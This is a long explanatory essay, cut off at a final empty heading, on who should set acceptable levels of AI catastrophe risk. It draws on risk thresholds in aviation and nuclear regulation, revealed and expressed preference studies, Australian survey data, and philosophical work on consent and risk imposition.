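# Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable: developers, regulators or the public

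## What "acceptable risk" means and who can set it

Acceptable risk is the risk of the option someone chooses, given its benefits and the alternatives. The term comes from engineering and public policy, where governments have long limited the risk from aircraft, nuclear plants and dangerous cargo. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question of how much risk to accept. Their most capable models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a weapon, and a company that releases such a model accepts that risk for people who had no part in the decision.

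*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by deploying a model, could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. If that increase is absolute, it is one extra chance in 10,000. The company accepts this risk whether or not anyone there has calculated it. If nobody has, a limit still exists in practice, but nobody outside the company can see or dispute it.

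Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold is the probability of a given harm above which an activity may not go ahead without changes. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, and is used as a stand-in for risk. AI companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. This is understandable because testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of an attack.

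Risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then trace how a model could lead to the harm, and work back to the level of capability at which the risk would cross that threshold. This method still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

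### Estimating, setting and checking

"Deciding how much risk is acceptable" involves estimating the risk, setting the limit, and checking that the company keeps to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard risk management process, which puts these jobs at different stages. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses how likely and how severe the harms are. It then compares the results with the criteria and, if the risk is too high, has to reduce it until the criteria are met.

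Fixing the limit first helps because a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its estimated risk acceptable, and an existing limit takes away some of that freedom. But a company that cannot move the limit can still try to lower its risk estimate to fit under it, so Koessler and colleagues treat checking the estimate as substantial work. A regulator might demand the reasoning behind the estimate, insist on outside assessors, or produce its own estimate. It could also require the company to divide the assessment among separate groups. One group would judge how much a model helps with the idea for a biological attack, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on through to releasing it. No assessor would then see how a single answer would affect the model's launch.

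Estimating the risk requires knowledge that no one party has in full. The developer knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while the government has intelligence about who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable. Setting the limit on acceptable risk requires judgements about how much to value a life, how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be when evidence is limited. A developer's expertise is a strong reason to give it a large part in the estimate, but a much weaker reason to let it set the limit.

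Estimating risk and setting the limit on it are not fully separate jobs, though. An assessor who estimates the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk that the model adds to a baseline, has to choose the baseline. It could be a world without current AI systems or one that already contains competitors' models, and the more dangerous the baseline, the smaller the added risk will look. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore sets part of the limit, even though the choice looks like a technical detail of the estimate.

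### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some other industries have explicit limits on risk. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two thresholds for the yearly risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

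The word "grossly" can require operators to spend more on safety than an ordinary cost-benefit test would. A hypothetical plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, or one expected death every ten years. A new safety system would halve the risk, preventing two expected deaths over 40 years. If the regulator values each of those lives at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. On an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator could refuse a system costing £5 million. Under ALARP it would very probably have to buy it, because £5 million is more than £4 million but not grossly more. Supporters like the steady pressure this puts on operators. Critics find the rule vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

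The upper UK bound is the same number as the 0.01% in the release example, but the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that the release sits at the edge of what nuclear regulators allow. The UK bound concerns one person's chance of dying in a year, whereas the AI figure concerns a weapon that might kill a great many people at once. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents with many deaths, and these limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a UK limit for the transport of dangerous substances puts the unacceptable level at 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels puts it at 1 in a billion. The two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, though they cover different activities.

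What a risk limit covers matters as much as its size. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total allowed risk roughly unchanged. An AI company that accepted an extra 0.01% risk with every release would have accepted a total of about 0.2% after twenty releases, so a limit per release means little unless we know roughly how many releases there will be.

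Government agencies set these limits, mostly without calculating them from first principles. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators used three methods. Some looked at the risks people already run in ordinary activities such as driving, an approach the engineer Chauncey Starr made prominent in 1969. A few did a cost-benefit analysis, notably in the maritime industry, though regulators there borrowed their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why one chance in a million per person per year turns up so often.

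The public had a modest role. Koessler and colleagues cite, as an example of public participation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consultation on the safety goals it published in 1983. Those goals also drew on a comparison with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. People could comment, but the Commission made the decision. Where regulators relied on everyday risks instead, the public influenced the decision only through the risks it already took, such as driving.

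### Why no universal number exists

The Commission had also paid for a study of whether anyone could find the right number. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) concluded that nobody could find one number for a whole society. Cambridge University Press published the argument as a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981.

Their reason is that people choose between options and accept a risk only as part of the option they choose. A driver who sets off for home accepts some chance of a crash because she wants to get home. She may accept a higher chance in order to pass a slow car, or a lower one by waiting until fewer drunk drivers are on the road, even though her attitude to danger is the same throughout. Similarly, a 0.01% chance of disaster from releasing an AI model might be tolerable if the model were the only route to an important medicine, but quite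 unreasonable if six more months of safety work would deliver the same medicine at a tenth of the risk. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has a large influence on how much risk is accepted. A company that asks only whether to release the model now or never has already ruled out the six-month delay.

A limit can still make sense for a particular activity. One in a billion per flight-hour can be a sensible limit for aircraft, whose benefits and alternatives people understand fairly well. But that does not justify regulators in copying the number for something with different benefits and alternatives.

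Fischhoff and colleagues compared three approaches to these decisions:

- Professional judgement, in which technical experts work out a solution from their training and experience.
- Formal analysis, in which analysts model the problem and calculate the best choice, as in cost-benefit analysis.
- "Bootstrapping", in which someone looks for a guide in the risks that society has lived with in the past, or in natural levels of a hazard such as background radiation.

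They judged each approach by seven criteria: whether it was comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions, and likely to help society learn from experience. No approach did well enough on all seven to be a reliable guide, because each covers some features of the problem and leaves out others.

Experts may only partly understand a new hazard, and people outside the profession sometimes know things about it that the experts do not. Formal analysis makes its assumptions easier to inspect, but an analyst still has to supply values, and people often have no settled values on unfamiliar questions, so their answers can change with the wording. Bootstrapping avoids asking anyone, but it assumes that people find the risks they have put up with acceptable.

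The choice of approach therefore largely determines who decides. Fischhoff and colleagues write that it carries "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter". Professional judgement leaves the decision to people with inside knowledge of the technology, who for AI are mostly the developers. Formal analysis favours analysts and the agencies that commission them. Bootstrapping in effect gives the decision to the markets and institutions that produced the risks it takes its numbers from, though it can look like the public's method because ordinary people run those risks.

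Fischhoff and colleagues recommended using several methods together and involving the public and its representatives. That is sensible advice, but a regulator who follows it still has to work out what to do when the methods give conflicting results.

### A test for every member of society

In a later article, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) made the more definite proposal that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The proposal is a reply to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across everyone. A landfill can pass this test while leaving its neighbours much worse off. A common defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Fischhoff replies that the winners do not have to pay, and that people who have seen how society distributes its wealth may reasonably expect to lose out repeatedly.

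Limits that ignore benefits do just as badly on this test. Suppose a regulator allows a one-in-a-million risk of death to a person who lives for 70 years at a factory's boundary. That limit is the same for a worker who moved there for cheap housing and a short commute as for a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the factory was built.

Fischhoff thinks a test that has to satisfy every person would fail if it required every person's vote. Nobody can form a considered view on every hazard, and anyone whose agreement was essential could hold out for most of the technology's profits. Some people would refuse almost any risk at any price. Fischhoff would instead bring together a random sample of citizens, like a jury, and give them time and help to work out which trade-offs they think are fair. The resulting standard would have to satisfy people with "reasonable" values. This excludes,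 for example, people who risk malnutrition to avoid faint traces of pesticide and people who routinely pass up free ways to be safer.

The procedure has three stages. In screening, the citizens identify risks so small that nobody would want anything in return for bearing them. In balancing, they say what benefit would make up for the larger risks. If a technology does not provide enough benefit, it must be made safer or compensation must be paid. In adjusting, the agency writes down exceptions in advance. It might demand higher compensation in poor communities, so that companies do not put hazards there just because it is cheap, or require further safety measures that cost little for the protection they give.

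Under Fischhoff's proposal, citizens supply the values, the agency decides which considerations the law allows, and scientists estimate whether a particular technology meets the standard. He admits that this serves the public without having the public make the decisions.

Unlike a bare threshold, the test takes into account that a person who gets almost nothing from an AI model may face the same chance of a pandemic as the company's shareholders. But it also has serious problems. The final step requires scientists to say with some stated confidence, perhaps 95%, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. The harm could also fall anywhere in the world, so a jury drawn from one country would be setting terms for people it does not represent. Finally, compensation after a catastrophe would not help the people it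 killed.

That leaves developers, regulators and the public as candidates to set the limit for AI. The case for developers is that they understand best what their models can do. The case for regulators is that they have legitimate authority, which is why Koessler and colleagues prefer them. The case for the public is that its members would suffer the harm, and most of them have never agreed to run the risk.

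## What behaviour and surveys show about the risks people accept

Researchers can infer how much risk the public accepts from what people do (revealed preferences), or they can ask people (expressed preferences). They first used both methods to study hazards such as cars and power stations, and people now use both in arguments about AI.

### Starr's calculation

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr argued that trial, error and correction had already led society to acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. He looked for those balances in old accident statistics, an approach that Fischhoff and colleagues later called bootstrapping.

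Starr needed one number for risk and another for benefit. For risk he used deaths per hour of exposure. If a million people each ski for 20 hours a year and 20 of them die, skiing carries a risk of one death per million hours. For the benefit of a voluntary activity such as skiing, he used the money that an average participant spends on it. For an involuntary one, such as living with electric power, he used what it adds to a person's yearly income. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew three conclusions:

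- The public accepts risks from voluntary activities that are roughly 1,000 times as high as those from involuntary ones.
- Accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can carry eight times the risk.
- People seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. In the US of the 1960s that rate was about one death per million hours of life.

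Starr supported the yardstick partly by observing that driving and flying became common as their risks fell towards the death rate from disease. He also found that the Vietnam War's risk to society as a whole was not very different from that of disease. But the deaths were mostly among young men, many of them conscripts, so it is odd to treat this as a risk that those exposed to it had accepted.

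Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, the power was about 6 once they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore allow about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The two fitted lines also cross, so there is no constant ratio of 1,000 between them.

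The involuntary line now rested on three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power), and moving any one of them could change it a great deal. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on the national income that would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that valuing it by the electricity industry's output gave about $100. Under the cube rule, a benefit ten times smaller makes the acceptable risk 1,000 times smaller, a factor as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

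Starr's other evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for the labour and only a small part for the danger. When they subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the cubic relationship became nearly linear. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones despite having fewer accidents, so wages depended on more than danger.

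A better dataset might fix some of these problems, but it would not show that people accept the risks they live with. Accident records measure actual risk, but people act on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. They may also have no affordable alternative. While car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' real disposable income grew about fourfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car, whatever they thought of the danger.

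Otway and Cohen rejected Starr's precise ratio, but they still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in whether people accept it. Although Starr had attached caveats to his results, others had begun to treat them almost as laws of behaviour.

### What the use of AI reveals

Regulators still rely on revealed preferences, mostly inferred from wages. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies in which American workers who face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year earn about $61 more. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per life, and US agencies use figures like this to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The inference is reasonable when workers know the danger and could take another job, because those who take the risk also get the money.

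Some uses of AI are similar. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for help with a court filing runs the risk that it will invent a case. If she knows that chatbots do this and uses one anyway, she has probably decided that the time saved is worth the risk to her.

A person's decision to use chatbots is no evidence of how much risk of an AI-assisted pandemic she would accept. If she gave them up, her chance of dying in that pandemic would be practically the same, because it would hit users and non-users alike. We can infer someone's attitude to a risk from her behaviour only if behaving differently would change the risk. High usage figures are therefore very poor evidence that people accept AI's worst dangers, though they are good evidence that people find it useful.

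Starr would presumably have classed such a catastrophe as an involuntary risk. But the level of an involuntary risk mostly reflects what companies did and what governments allowed. If we read it as the public's preference, any risk that a developer imposes becomes acceptable once people have lived with it for a while. Starr's method also assumes that past accidents are an adequate guide, and AI catastrophes have no record of deaths to put on the graph.

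### Asking people directly

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues surveyed 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands.

One group rated how risky each item was and another rated its benefits. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave an acceptable level. For example, if an item scored 50 for risk and participants said it should be five times safer, its acceptable level was 10.

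Respondents said an activity should be safer in about half of their judgements, and that its risk was about right in only 40%. This is direct evidence against Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Perceived risk had little relationship to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk rose somewhat with benefit (the correlations were 0.31 and 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). Respondents therefore wanted a pattern a little like the one Starr thought already existed.

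They also rated each item on nine scales, such as how new the risk was, how well science understood it and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. The answers varied mostly along two dimensions, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they cannot control it, it could kill many at once, and some people get the benefits while others bear the danger. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Slovic reported that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want the government to regulate it, whereas experts' risk ratings mostly follow the expected number of deaths.

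People are also stricter about risks that are unfamiliar, unfairly distributed or potentially catastrophic, which complicates Starr's double standard. An AI-assisted pandemic would be all of these, so Slovic's account predicts that the public will want tight limits on AI even if the estimated probability of disaster is small.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans. People ranked the risks in much the same order as 35 years earlier (a correlation of 0.83), and dread had become more influential. But the share of judgements that an activity should be safer had dropped from 50% to 26%, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Both samples were small and the 1978 group was unusually uniform, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

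Some of the 2013 answers are hard to take literally. People gave handguns the highest risk score of the 30 items, 77, and on average thought that risk was about right. They gave skiing a score of 29 and wanted it to be about 12 times safer. These answers imply that the acceptable level of risk is 28 times as high for handguns as for skiing. Regulators shouldn't set limits from numbers like these, although the rankings of perceived risk look much more dependable.

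The two dimensions also have critics. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained and that researchers have measured dread badly. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, US data on COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always produce the same two dimensions. Slovic's account still usefully describes what bothers people about a hazard, but it supports only tentative predictions of opinion on a new technology.

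### Whether fear misdirects protection

Scholars disagree about whether regulators should follow the public when people fear a hazard more than its expected deaths seem to justify. Slovic and Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how values shape beliefs about risk, think such fears often reflect values that experts leave out. Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think fear often leads governments to protect people from the wrong things.

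Slovic argues that even counting deaths involves a value judgement. Between 1950 and 1970, US coal mines became much safer measured by deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per thousand miners. A mining company and a union could disagree about whether safety had improved without either getting a fact wrong. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argue more broadly, against Sunstein, that disputes about risk are often disputes about how people want to live, and that treating them as technical problems for experts takes those questions away from voters.

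Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) describes a polluted site in New Hampshire where the last part of the clean-up cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year without significant harm, and the extra work would have raised this to 245 days. No children played there, because it was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of expert civil servants to move money from cases like this to larger dangers. Sunstein's psychological explanation is that when people can vividly imagine a terrible outcome, they react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect.

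Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes a study in which researchers gave people information about the emissions and health risks of different energy sources and asked them to design a low-carbon electricity supply. The researchers concluded that the public would support a lot more nuclear power if its opinions matched the actual risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) also suggests that, across several technologies, people who find a technology useful tend to rate it as safer. A technology's usefulness doesn't reduce its risk, though it can be a good reason to accept that risk.

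People who dread a hazard don't always give it priority. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, although motor vehicles cause more deaths. Yet they wanted motor vehicles to become five to eight times safer and nuclear power only about two and a half times safer. The answers were noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that how risky people think a hazard is differs from how much they want done about it.

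How much weight a fear should get depends largely on whether it rests on a factual mistake. Someone who opposes a reactor because she thinks it could explode like an atomic bomb should change her mind when she learns that it can't. But someone who thinks that losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents hasn't made a factual mistake, and regulators who set stricter limits for accidents with many deaths partly agree with her. Sunstein and Breyer therefore have the better case on how to estimate risk, and Slovic and Kahan on where to set the limit.

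AI also lacks the calm experts usually cited to argue that the public's fear is misdirected. UQ News (2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. The surveys asked about different outcomes, so we can't say which group is more worried, but a regulator who listened to these experts instead of the public would have no obvious reason to relax.

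### What Australians said about AI

The most direct evidence on acceptable AI risk comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

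Noetel's article gives the percentages without the wording of the questions, which makes them harder to interpret. Almost anyone would ask for aviation-level safety if they had to give up nothing for it. The question about delay is more informative because respondents had to choose between two options, and the safer one meant waiting longer. But a ten-year delay is abstract, and respondents might have answered differently if they had pictured a particular medicine arriving ten years late.

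The answers also don't give one consistent limit on acceptable risk. If half would refuse a 1% risk, roughly half would accept it, unless many were undecided. Since 94% asked for aviation-level safety, at least four in ten must have asked for that and also accepted the 1% risk. But a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity means 8 million expected deaths, or more than 50,000 years of airline deaths at the current rate. The demand for aviation-level safety is better understood as a strong wish for caution than as a number for regulators to enforce.

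### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, or 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' estimates. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so the lower figure implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. The article compares this to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

It gives forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, but doesn't show how to get from those forecasts to yearly deaths. The forecasts match those from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction separately. The calculation below uses the tournament's forecasts, a population of 8 billion and a period of 75 years, and assumes that any catastrophe short of extinction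 kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

| | Forecasters with strong track records | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

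Both results are close to Noetel's, so he probably calculated his figures this way. About two-thirds of the lower figure comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which is a judgement about an event that has never happened, whereas the aviation figure is a count of actual deaths. The calculation also spreads the AI deaths evenly over 75 years, although such a catastrophe would very probably not happen and, if it did, would kill a vast number of people at once.

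The choice of aviation as the comparison also affects the result. Among 8 billion people, 600,000 expected deaths a year gives each person a risk of about 1 in 13,000 a year. That is just under the UK nuclear regulator's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, so the same estimate could count as tolerable under ALARP, though a limit designed for accidents with many deaths could be far stricter. The AI experts' estimate, at about 1 in 1,900, would exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit.

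### From public opinion to a decision

Australians are clearer about whom they distrust than about how much AI risk they would accept. In the SARA survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. The Safe AI Campaign, which advocates regulation, reports in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) that almost two-thirds think AI is moving too fast. It also says that "most" people think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

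These results are a good reason to doubt a developer who says that the public is comfortable with the risks the developer takes. But they don't give the government a limit to adopt, because Australians are split about evenly on whether to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for very large benefits. If the half who would accept that risk got their way, the other half would be exposed to it too, and a survey can't show whether that would be fair.

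## Whether people may be exposed to risk without their consent

If a company takes a risk that half the public would refuse, those people can complain that nobody asked them. But requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would stop far more than AI. Any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, because each car slightly raises her chance of being run over, and one household could shut down a power station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls the result "a society of stalemates".

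Dropping the rule and considering only the total of benefits and harms causes the opposite problem, because a large enough gain to some people could then justify any danger to others. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that, under this approach, risking your own life for some advantage is morally no different from risking someone else's for the same advantage.

Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that allows some risk impositions (acts that expose others to a chance of harm) and forbids the rest. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to keep a right against being put at risk without forbidding everyday activities. The right could apply only to risks above a certain threshold, or other considerations could sometimes override it.

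### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of individual rights and a minimal state, Robert Nozick describes each person as surrounded by a moral boundary that others may cross with her consent. He asks why a society should ever prohibit people from crossing it without consent, instead of allowing it and making them pay full compensation. Full compensation means enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened.

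Part of his answer is that the risk of harm causes fear. A man who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, will spend the month afraid. Only people whose arms are broken get the money, so nobody compensates the others for their fear.

Compensation also sets an unfair price. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 for the right to expose a neighbour to a hazard, and she would accept $100. If they had to negotiate, they might settle on $300. If the company can expose her without her consent and compensate her afterwards, she gets $100 and the company keeps the whole $400 gain.

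Nozick still doesn't want to ban every boundary crossing, because it may be impossible or very expensive to find the victims beforehand. Risk makes the problem harder, because he finds no principled way to say how unlikely a rights violation must be before it is permissible to risk it. A limit on expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) doesn't solve this. In the tradition he defends, even stealing a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum amount of harm from which to work out the limit.

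Nozick is left with three policies for a risky act: ban it, allow it if the person responsible pays those who are actually harmed, or allow it if she pays everyone she puts at risk. Paying everyone is fairer but very cumbersome. Paying only the victims is easier, but no company could pay for a global pandemic, and Nozick observes that allowing an act only if someone makes an impossible payment amounts to banning it. He is less sure about acts that only risk causing harm the person couldn't pay for, since banning them would restrict many acts that turn out to hurt nobody.

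### Actual, representative and hypothetical consent

*Risk and Consent* (MacLean, 1982) considered decisions that a central authority makes for large numbers of people. MacLean thought consent was the most promising way to justify them, even though nobody can obtain actual consent from so many people. He therefore described three other models of consent, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial.

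Governments mostly rely on representative consent, in which voters choose a government that accepts risks on their behalf. This is weaker than the consent a patient gives a surgeon, because it also binds people who voted against that government. But those people can campaign against the decision and vote again, whereas people outside an AI company cannot vote out its board.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rules with the highest expected well-being. Harsanyi's choosers would accept a small risk of disaster for a large enough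 benefit, while Rawls's would be much more cautious. The amount of risk people would hypothetically accept therefore depends heavily on how the philosopher sets up the choice.

Under contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Each person's objection counts separately, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. This comparison is clear when the outcomes are certain, but Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation* that even a gun fired at someone's head might jam. A contractualist therefore needs an account of risk to say anything about real decisions.

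Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks contractualism can help explain why people may reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. Under one principle he considers, whether an act is permissible depends on the aims it is consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. A careful driver's trip is consistent with the aim that nobody gets hurt. A developer's decision to skip an affordable safety test would presumably be harder to reconcile with that aim.

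Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) instead takes the ex ante view, which judges a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains this view with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

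Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is worth 8 to her, because she is certain to live with a paralysed leg. The second is worth 9.99, because it gives her a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second, because the doctors could tell every child that they did what was best for her given the odds. On the rival ex post view, the choice depends on how the worst-off people end up. This favours the first vaccine, because some children will almost certainly die with the second, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg.

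Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill one of them, Zeta, or disfigure the other 25, which would lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Frick would save Zeta. But if the glass is opaque and nobody knows which hostage would die, each has an expected well-being of about 9.6 if the villain kills one hostage and 9.5 if he disfigures the rest, so Frick would allow the killing. It's hard to see why making the glass opaque should make the killing acceptable. The objection matters for AI because nobody can name a model's victims in advance, and on Frick's view this makes everyone's complaint small.

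### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, may expose one another to danger because each is allowed to do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Someone who bears the risk of living near a power station may get cheap electricity and may expose people who live far from it to the risk of their driving.

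Hansson's condition avoids the universal veto, because nobody has to agree. It also requires the system to benefit the person who runs the risk, so a favourable total is not enough. It is similar to Fischhoff's test that a technology should benefit every member of society, but Hansson also requires the exchange to be fair.

AI companies would struggle to meet Hansson's condition at present. Their models may expose a farmer who has never used a chatbot to a pandemic, while she poses almost no risk to their shareholders. She might eventually get better medicines from AI, but a possible benefit that nobody has arranged for her to receive is a poor exchange for a risk she already runs. The condition also requires someone to judge whether the system is fair.

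### Eight billion people and a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a technology gives each of the 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the chances are independent, as with a rare side effect of a drug, about 8,000 people will die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. If the chances are perfectly correlated, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

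Many people would find a risk of extinction worse than another risk with the same number of expected deaths, but anyone who judges risks only by expected deaths has to treat the two as equal. A utilitarian can count extinction as worse by including the future people who would never be born. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites an estimate that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is equivalent to 10 billion expected deaths.

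Häggström doesn't rely on this sum, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can give absurd results. Some estimates of the future population are so large that even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction comes to trillions of expected deaths. Even crossing a road probably has a greater than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

Frick's view can't distinguish the case of 8,000 scattered deaths from the case of extinction, because each person's prospects are identical in both. Hansson's condition can't either if the benefits are the same. Nozick's policy of paying the victims can, because the company could compensate the families after 8,000 scattered deaths, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

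Surprisingly, the ex post view makes the extinction risk look far easier to justify than the independent risks. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes a version that ranks people from worst-off to best-off in each possible outcome, then discounts each position's complaint by the chance that whoever occupies it escapes harm. The independent risks produce more than 7,700 complaints against death at almost full strength, while the extinction risk produces 8 billion complaints, each at a millionth of full strength. Contractualists compare single complaints and don't add them up, so the larger number of complaints against the extinction risk doesn't make it harder to justify.

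*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving priority to complaints that we know belong to an actual person over complaints that may turn out to belong to nobody. This might be right for choosing between vaccines, but it would be a dangerous basis for limits on extinction risk. A regulator who used contractualism to set those limits would need a separate reason to avoid very large disasters.

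### Developers as judges in their own cause

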